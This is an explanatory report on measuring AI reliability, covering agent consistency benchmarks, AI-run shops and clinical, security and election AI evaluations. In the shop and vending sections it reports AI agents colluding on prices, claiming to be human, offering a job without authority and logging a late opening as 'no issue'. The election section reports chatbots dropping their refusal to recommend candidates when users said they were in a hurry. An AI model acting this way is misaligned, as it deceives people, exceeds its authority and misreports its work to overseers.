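An agent can complete a task and then fail it an hour later with the same model, instructions and files. One reason is that language models, by design, pick each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which should make every run identical.

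In practice, runs still differ. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of an addition can slightly change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Rabanser and colleagues list several causes of such differences, including the way a chip schedules its work and the number of other requests the server is processing. These differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

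If an agent picks a different word, it may run a different search query, get back different pages and take different next steps, whereas a chatbot that picks a different word usually gives much the same answer. The agent's surroundings can also change between runs, for example when a website is redesigned or a connection times out.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who run each task several times can report two figures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If an agent completes a task with probability p and the runs are independent, then

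pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

For a whole benchmark, the tester averages these over the tasks. Suppose two agents both have 80% accuracy. One, the fixed agent, always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest. The other, the variable agent, has an 80% chance of succeeding each time it tries any task.

| | Fixed agent | Variable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
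| pass^5 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.0 | 0.36 |

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as (2p − 1)² averaged over the tasks. It is 1 if each task always has the same result and 0 if every result is a coin toss. A tester has to estimate p from a few runs, which makes an agent look more consistent than it is. With five runs per task, the variable agent would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36.

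Which agent is better depends on whether somebody can check the result before it takes effect. A programmer with a good set of tests can run the variable agent until its code passes, which will almost always happen within five tries. An airline whose agent issues refunds can't do that, because the first run has already moved the money. The airline would be better off with the fixed agent, once its staff have learned which requests the agent fails on and send those to a person.

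### How errors add up over a long task

The same multiplication applies within a single run. If a task has n steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability s, its chance of finishing without an error is sⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents often recover, for instance when a program fails to run and the error message shows why. If the agent with 99% success per step repaired half its errors, its chance of completing 50 steps would rise from 60.5% to 78%. If it repaired nine in ten, the chance would be 95%, the same as for an agent that made a tenth as many errors.

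Errors also cluster within runs. An agent that misreads its instructions early on may get many later steps wrong, so the same number of errors can affect fewer runs.

A second agent that checks the first may miss its errors, because the two may not fail independently. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together.

### Fifteen models, five runs each

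Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured the reliability of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers used twelve metrics to measure four dimensions of reliability drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome in each run; same kinds of action; same order of actions; similar cost and time |
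| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail; when data formats and tool names change; when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration (stated confidence matches the success rate); discrimination (higher confidence on successes than on failures); the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no broken rule; severity of the harm when the agent breaks one |

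Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, with agents issuing refunds and changing bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser's team used only the remaining 26.

Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. The researchers also gave the models five rewordings of each instruction, changed data formats (a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM), and injected faults into tools, logins and connections with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the logs for broken rules and judged how serious each violation was.

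Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The overall score leaves out safety because an average could hide a rare disaster. Outcome consistency was low throughout. From one run to the next, agents tended to use the same kinds of action but in a different order, and their costs varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

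Most models lost almost no accuracy when the researchers injected faults or changed formats, yet some lost a lot when the researchers reworded the request. One likely reason is that a failed tool call usually returns an error message, so the agent can try again, while a misread request produces no warning. Rewording reduced accuracy more on GAIA than on τ-bench. An airline request in τ-bench leads to only a few possible actions however the customer phrases it, but an agent that misreads a research question in GAIA can start with the wrong web search and get every later step wrong as a result.

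Calibration improved clearly in newer models, especially Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The difference matters to an operator deciding which results to check, because an agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the operator find the failures. Newer models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund.

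The two benchmarks cover a small part of the work that agents do, and with only 26 airline tasks, each task counts for almost four percentage points. The researchers used one harness for each benchmark, and products such as Claude Code could give different results. GPT-4o's safety judgements may also be wrong. The tests ran at temperature zero, which removes a source of variation that many operators keep, so consistency in live use could be even lower.

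The slow progress on consistency is harder to interpret. An agent that fails a task every time has an outcome consistency of 1. If a newer model solves the task half the time, it performs better, but its consistency drops to 0. The trend could therefore be flat partly because newer models sometimes solve tasks that earlier models always failed.

### Does reliability follow from capability?

Until models reach 100% accuracy, reliability needs its own measurement, because two models with equal accuracy can differ in reliability as much as the fixed and variable agents do. Some people would object that a capable enough model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model with 100% accuracy, which can't be inconsistent, but they say that current models are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests as models improve.

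The reply is convincing at 80% accuracy, but it weakens as accuracy rises. If runs are independent, 80% accuracy is compatible with a pass^5 anywhere between 0.33 and 0.80. At 99%, the range is 0.95 to 0.99. An operator whose agent does routine work with 99% accuracy would therefore learn little from measuring outcome consistency. The operator would still need to know what happens when customers phrase things differently, and how much damage the 1% of failures can do.

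### Time horizons and the half-life model

METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It estimates this horizon from a curve of success rate against task length, which also gives an 80% horizon. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, and both were doubling about every seven months. The researchers had too few tasks to measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

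Horizons have grown a great deal since then, but the shape of the curve still matters, because a business usually needs a success rate well above 50%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple shape. For every minute that a person would need, the agent has the same chance of failing, so

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where S(t) is the success rate on tasks that take a person time t, and h is the 50% horizon. The horizon then works like a half-life. An agent with a 10-hour horizon completes half of all 10-hour tasks and a quarter of all 20-hour tasks. The curve would have this shape if longer tasks were chains of more subtasks and failing any one of them failed the whole task. Ord found that it fitted METR's data well but did not know whether it would fit other kinds of task.

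A constant failure rate implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, whereas METR had found a quarter to a sixth. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted the Weibull curve, a more flexible one that adds a shape parameter k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)ᵏ)

The hazard rate (the chance of failing in the next minute, given success so far) is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what this would mean for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

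| Success rate needed | Longest task if k = 1 | Longest task if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

The type of curve METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Ord concluded that nobody yet knows which is right, so an operator can't reliably work out a 99% horizon from a published 50% one.

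### Do agents get safer as a task goes on?

Ord took the low values of k to mean that an agent's hazard rate falls as it works. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curve can't establish this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape even when the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 40 hours. The combined success rate drops to 74% in the first hour, a loss of 26%, but falls only from 50% to 44% between four and eight hours, a loss of about 3% of the remaining successes each hour. By then the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so most of its remaining successes are on easy ones.

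Repeated runs can help distinguish the two explanations. If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of an equally difficult two-hour task (61% in the example). If the hazard falls as a task goes on, the second hour is safer than the first, so the agent is more likely to succeed in the two-hour run than in both one-hour runs.

Zhao applied this comparison to METR's records and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of METR's two data releases, the results suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models. In the newer release, nine of the ten leading models showed signs of a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao included only the tasks that METR had timed people doing.

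Even the stronger result has two possible explanations, because METR never gave an agent the same task at two lengths. The hazard may rise because mistakes accumulate, or longer tasks may be harder for an agent in ways that human completion time doesn't measure. Researchers could test this by running shortened versions of the same task many times. For now, a constant hazard is a reasonable rough guide near the 50% horizon but a poor one at 99%.

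METR's agents also look more consistent than those in the Princeton study. Zhao cites an analysis in which every run had the same result in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. In another analysis, the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, that length would be a little over four hours. METR's tasks range from under two minutes to more than four hours, which probably explains part of the agreement between runs, since many models always pass the shortest tasks and always fail the longest.

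### A simulated business and real ones

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, tests whether a model can stay on course for much longer. The model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. On the leaderboard of 23 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra came first with an average of $15,515 over five runs, plus or minus $1,074, and Claude Opus 5 came second with $11,182, plus or minus $2,094. Both are newer than any model in the Princeton study, but a single run of Opus 5 could still easily finish $2,000 away from its average.

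Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would reach a balance of roughly $63,000, four times Astra's. A high balance also doesn't mean that a model behaved well. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version in which models with competing machines coordinated prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

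Andon Labs also worked with Anthropic on a real shop, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply, and at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes how the shop did with better tools and newer models, first Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what each item had cost, browse suppliers' websites and set itself reminders. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them, one of the most effective changes. Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London.

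A second agent, installed as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots, a pattern similar to the joint failures that Pan and colleagues describe.

Staff still had to step in. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the January price of onions until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. A simulation designer would be unlikely to think of either case.

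The shop's results also depended on its customers. Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to exploit a similar set-up in their newsroom. Futurism reports that the AI started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a larger shop in San Francisco, run by a Claude-based agent called Luna. The company gave Luna $100,000 and signed a lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). After five months, slightly more than $60,000 was left and revenue had reached about $20,000, etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports. Andon Labs also had to pay Anthropic about $20,000 for the model. If the budget had covered both that bill and five months' rent, at most $2,500 would have gone to stock and wages. Some costs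 were therefore probably paid from other funds, which would make the real loss larger than the fall in the balance.

These amounts can't be compared with a Vending-Bench score, because the simulated business pays $2 a day for its site and employs nobody. Andon Labs can restart the simulation from the same point five times, but it can't rerun the shop's first five months, so nobody can calculate a pass^k for Luna. Based on its experience with real machines, Andon Labs has made the simulation more realistic by adding dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds.

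The best models in the simulation keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. In the real shop, however, Luna forgot an attendance policy it had written. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts before Andon Labs prompted Luna to search its memory for the policy, and Luna then recommended dismissal. The problem returned in July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), an employee who had warned of a half-hour delay opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged it as "no issue".

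## How large has the gap been in clinics and public places?

Measuring how far a system falls short in live use requires two figures that count the same kind of failure, one from a controlled test and one from real use. Luna's shop had no such pair, and few AI products do. Some of the best pairs come from American hospitals, where one company's models run at hundreds of sites and researchers can compare the predictions with what happened to the patients.

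### A sepsis alarm and its replacement

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can make organs fail, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. In 2018 the medical-records company Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. AUROC measures how well the scores separate patients who develop sepsis from those who don't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside evaluations with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65.

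Results also varied widely between hospitals, from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Some hospitals therefore got the performance Epic had reported, while at least one got results slightly worse than chance, which would score 0.5.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest three reasons for the shortfall. The model used antibiotics as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection. Its scores had been compared with nonclinical labels instead of clinical signs of sepsis. It also transferred poorly between hospitals. If the labels were part of the problem, some of the gap comes from changing what counted as sepsis and would have appeared even without live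 use.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune on records of its own past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for it, again from three sites. Wong and colleagues checked it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, starting when each one switched it on, and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. The live results matched the developer's test this time and were better at two of the four health systems. The old model scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

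| Second version, in live use | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, one result per visit | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC, every score counted separately | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Alarm threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

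The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When Wong and colleagues counted each score as a separate prediction, the AUROC fell by 0.06 to 0.14 for the same model and patients. That drop is close to the gap between Epic's figures and the pooled result for the first version. A buyer comparing two AUROCs therefore needs to know whether each was calculated per patient or per score.

The thresholds also differ a lot. If Michigan had used Emory's setting of 37, its alarm would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. Wong and colleagues think the model detects sepsis better in people who arrive with it than in people who develop it in hospital, and Michigan and Oregon treat more patients with complicated conditions and long stays.

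Because sepsis is rare, at least 74% of the patients flagged at each site did not develop it, even with a good AUROC. The model also can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour with no count available. Counting those patients as missed lowers the share of cases caught at Michigan from 60% to 42%.

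The live figures could be slightly too high for another reason. The researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alarm can prompt a doctor to place those orders. The effect was probably small, since the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new model arrived. All four systems had tuned the model first, so a hospital that skips this step can't rely on their results. In August 2025, by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

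### When patients have to use the answer

Hospital staff get sepsis alerts without asking, but someone who consults a chatbot about a headache has to describe the symptoms and then decide what to do with the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost in these steps.

Researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to play the patient in scenarios written by doctors, such as one in which a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group whose members used whatever they normally would at home.

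When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, most of whom searched the web or relied on what they knew, did better at this than the people using chatbots. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3% of the time. People using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

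The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of their conversations with participants, about 26 percentage points less often than when they were tested alone. Participants named a relevant condition in their final answers less often still, by at least another 34 points. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts closely and found that 16 users had left out necessary details in their first message. Only seven of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later.

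People were also poor at choosing among the model's suggestions. Conversations contained an average of 2.2 possible conditions, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking at random. Some of the errors came from the models. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was correctly told to get emergency care.

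Two tests without real users failed to predict these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on multiple-choice questions about the same conditions, even when their users scored below 20% on the scenarios. Bean and colleagues also had another model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but how well they did on a scenario did not predict how well real people did on it.

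The study is still a controlled experiment. Real patients can feel where the pain is, which might make it easier to describe, but they may also be frightened. The three models date from 2024 and have long been replaced. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, which could narrow the gap considerably. More medical knowledge would help much less, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition almost every time they were given all the facts.

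### A clinic tool that needed a second attempt

Trained clinicians can also fail to use good advice. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship provide most of the care. In February 2024 it introduced AI Consult, which used a language model to comment on a visit when the clinician clicked a button. Penda's own reviewers checked 100 of its responses, rated 85 better than neutral and found none unsafe. But Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

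Penda released a rebuilt version of the tool in January 2025. It now checks every visit automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians can ignore a yellow signal but have to open a red one before they continue.

Much of the work went into timing. Penda first ran the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Engineers changed the check to run when the clinician finishes a section of the record. In testing, closing one red alert could trigger another check on a half-written section, causing repeated, pointless pop-ups until they fixed it. They also made red alerts about missing medical history harder to trigger, because these had appeared too often. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because even a better answer would have been useless if it arrived after the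 decision.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with about half of the clinicians using the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. That is one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. The benefit grew after Penda began encouraging staff to use the tool. The first version's 60% is a rate of use and the second version's 16% is a reduction in errors, so comparing them doesn't measure how much the redesign itself improved care.

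Reviewing records can mislead here, because a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make their care look better even if they treat patients the same way. A later randomised trial of AI Consult therefore measured patient outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, as judged by experts.

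Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, ReachMD reports. If the two groups were about the same size, roughly 107 patients had failed treatment in the first and 97 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the earlier study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the rest said in follow-up calls that they were not feeling better. That difference favors the AI group but could also be due to chance. Clinicians in the later trial did make better decisions with the tool, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

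These results are compatible because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure with or without the tool, so fewer clinician mistakes could improve that figure only slightly. Epocrates notes that detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients. So far, there is good evidence that AI Consult improves decisions, but none that it improves patients' short-term health.

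### Mammograms with fewer readings

Counting interval cancers is an unusually good way to find out what a breast screening system missed. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some of these cancers grow after the mammogram, but a programme that misses more tumours will have more interval cancers.

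Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report this measure for MASAI, a Swedish trial, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. The trial assigned 53,043 women to the AI group and 52,872 to standard screening between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

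HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women against 93. The researchers called the AI-supported method non-inferior, meaning they could rule out that it was worse by more than a margin they had set in advance. A difference of 11 women is too small to prove that it was better. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, according to Epocrates. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

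This is strong evidence of a good result in live use. The result was probably due in large part to the clinics still having a radiologist read every mammogram. MASAI does not show how much accuracy the software lost between laboratory testing and live use, because both of its groups were in live screening. It also did not test screening without any radiologist.

### A weapons scanner that found no guns

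Live figures are much harder to interpret when nobody can find out what the system missed. In the summer of 2024, New York police tried out AI-powered weapons scanners from Evolv at 20 subway stations. Newsday reports that 2,749 scans over 30 days produced 118 false alarms, a rate of 4.29%. The scans found no guns. They found 12 knives, but police would not say whether these were illegal or permitted pocket knives, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns in one-month*. If all 12 were permitted, the rate of unnecessary alarms was 4.7%.

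For every 10,000 riders scanned, a rate of 4.29% means 429 needless stops. The pilot can't supply the other half of the scanner's accuracy, the share of guns it detects, because

detection rate = guns detected / guns carried through

and the number carried through is unknown. If no rider in the sample had a gun, the result is zero divided by zero. If three riders had guns, the scanner missed all three. The mayor's office argued that the scanners had deterred people from bringing guns at all, amNewYork reports. That is possible, but the same zero would appear with a scanner that deterred everyone and one that detected nothing. Police could have measured the detection rate by sending officers through with unloaded guns, mixed in with ordinary riders.

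The four-sentence police statement also left out how long each scan took, how many officers the scanners needed and how many riders refused. Before the pilot began, Evolv had already faced accusations of doctoring its own test results to make its scanners look more effective (Fortune, 2024). The pilot is now more than two years old, so the current false-alarm rate may be quite different.

### Chatbots and voters' questions

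The October 2026 test of seven chatbots on voting measured their error rate in testing but not in live use. Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) explains that the nonprofit's researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, kept the exact wording and covered every candidate in 63 close races. These questions are closer to real use than invented ones would be. Still, people may phrase things differently for a chatbot than for a search engine, and nobody outside the companies knows how often voters asked each question. The 13.9% error rate on voting logistics could therefore be higher or lower than the rate voters experienced.

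A test that stops at the first reply can miss what a chatbot tells voters who ask again. NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for, and all five declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry, four of the chatbots produced lists of candidates.

Anthropic's objection that Claude's safeguards may have been off in the developer interface resembles an earlier one from Meta. In early 2024 an investigation by AI Democracy Projects and Proof News found that chatbots gave inaccurate election information more than half the time. Meta replied that the model tested, Llama 2, was meant for developers, and that most of its consumer product's answers to the same prompts sent people to official sources, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*. In 2026 the nonprofit cited its own internal study as evidence that Claude's two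 interfaces gave comparable results. Both comparisons came from a party to the dispute, so it remains unclear how much the interface matters.

CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) describes how Princeton University researchers tested ChatGPT through people's own accounts, using a browser extension. In the first round, with 160 users, 78% of the answers to questions seeking voting advice cited Democracy Works, a source of official voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. When the researchers repeated the test with 167 users about a week after the election, none of the answers cited it, though many of the questions were now in the past tense, which may explain part of the change. A test through the developer interface could easily miss a feature like that, and even a test of ChatGPT itself can be out of date within weeks.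 The researchers measured political slant, not accuracy, so their work doesn't provide an error rate for live use.

Error rates also depend heavily on what counts as an error. The nonprofit's error rate on voting logistics would have been 5.9% if it had counted only answers that could lead someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a step. Across all its questions, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error. Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models, tested eight on election questions and found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*.

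The two groups tested different models with different questions, and Forum AI may have checked more strictly. Answer length could matter just as much. Suppose each statement a chatbot makes independently has a 97.5% chance of being right. A two-statement answer then has a 4.9% chance of containing an error, and a 20-statement answer has a 39.7% chance. A chatbot could therefore go from the nonprofit's error rate to Forum AI's by writing longer answers, even if each statement were as accurate as before.

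### Which results get published

The cases above are not a fair sample of AI systems in use. A hospital has little reason to publish a paper about a model that is as accurate as it expected, and few newspapers would cover one. For example, performance dropped much less for Epic's model for predicting which patients will have to return to hospital than for its first sepsis alarm. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.73 for the readmission model, and the meta-analysis that found 0.65 for the sepsis model found 0.70 for this one, pooled from five studies.

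Companies, by contrast, have an incentive to publish their successes. Staff of Penda and OpenAI co-wrote the first AI Consult study, although independent physicians rated the visits. Even careful outside evaluations tend to come from places with unusual resources. Three of the four health systems that evaluated Epic's second sepsis model are university systems, but 95 organisations were using it, and many of them may not have researchers to tune it and check the results. Averaging the published gaps would therefore not give a typical gap, and the result could be too large or too small.

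Only four of the eight systems below have two figures that can be compared, and for the medical advice chatbots, the second comes from people acting out scenarios.

| System | Test figure | Live figure, or nearest to it | Main reason for the difference, or limit on the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, first version | AUROC 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | Different labels for sepsis, antibiotics as an input, poor transfer between hospitals |
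| Epic sepsis model, second version | AUROC 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 | Each hospital tuned it first |
| Epic readmission model | AUROC 0.73 | 0.70 | Small gap |
| Chatbots giving medical advice | 94.9% named a relevant condition | Under 34.5% with users | Users left out details and did not pick out the right suggestions |
| AI Consult, second version | No comparable figure | 16% fewer diagnostic errors; treatment failure 2.2% with it, 2.0% without | Better decisions rarely changed a two-week outcome |
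| AI-supported mammography | No comparable figure | 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI, 1.76 without | Both groups were in live screening |
| Evolv scanners | No comparable figure | 4.29% false alarms, no guns found | Number of guns carried is unknown |
| Chatbots on voting logistics | 13.9% of answers wrong or outdated | No comparable figure | Voters' real questions and answers are not public |

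## How much testing would a reliability claim need?

A few hundred questions are enough to show that a chatbot gets about one in seven voting questions wrong. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 requests takes a much longer test, because a system that fails more often than that may still get through a test of ordinary length without failing.

### The rule of three

Suppose each request fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n requests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

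p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 increases with the number of failed trials, to 4.7 for one failure and 7.8 for three.

| Claim | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With three failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 | 780 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 7,800 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 78,000 |

These numbers apply only if the tester fixes the length of the test in advance. Someone who keeps extending a test until the system passes will pass too many bad systems. A good system can also fail the test. One with a tenth of the failure rate that a 99.9% claim allows still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials.

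A system can pass 3,000 trials without a failure and still have a failure rate of 0.1%. On a service that handles ten million requests a day, that is 10,000 failures a day. To show that the service fails at most once a day, the tester would need 30 million trials without a failure, which is three days of its traffic with every answer checked.

### Why 3,000 tests may count as 200

The rule of three counts independent trials, but test cases are often related. A tester may write one question about returning a product and fill in 30 different products. If the chatbot gets the first version right, it will probably get the others right too, so they add little evidence. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. A standard approximation from survey statistics is

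effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of cases per template and r is the correlation between results from the same template. For 3,000 clean cases built from 100 templates:

| Correlation r | Effective sample size | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 769 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

A tester can't estimate r from a run with no failures, because every result is the same. The tester has to take r from an earlier test that had failures, or assume a value.

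Doubts about whether test results are independent can even make a longer run without failures less convincing. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) considered an assessor who starts 75% confident that software fails at most once in 100,000 uses and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Under their deliberately cautious method, the assessor's confidence rises and then falls as the software passes more tests without failing. A reliable system would produce a very long run without failures, but so would a test that is too easy or a grader that misses failures. In some cases, the assessor is more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none.

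If a grader catches only a random 80% of failures, the tester needs 3,750 clean trials instead of 3,000. If it always misses one kind of failure, the tester can't put an upper limit on how often that kind occurs, no matter how many clean trials they run. A grader that wrongly rejects 1% of good answers would flag about 30 good answers in a run of 3,000, and staff would have to check each one.

The evidence also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues advise operators to retest the affected parts whenever a model, prompt, tool or workflow changes. Staff who check 500 answers a day need six days for 3,000 trials and 60 days for 30,000. If the company changes its prompt every month and restarts the test each time, the staff will never finish the 30,000 trials.

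### The limits on proving very high reliability

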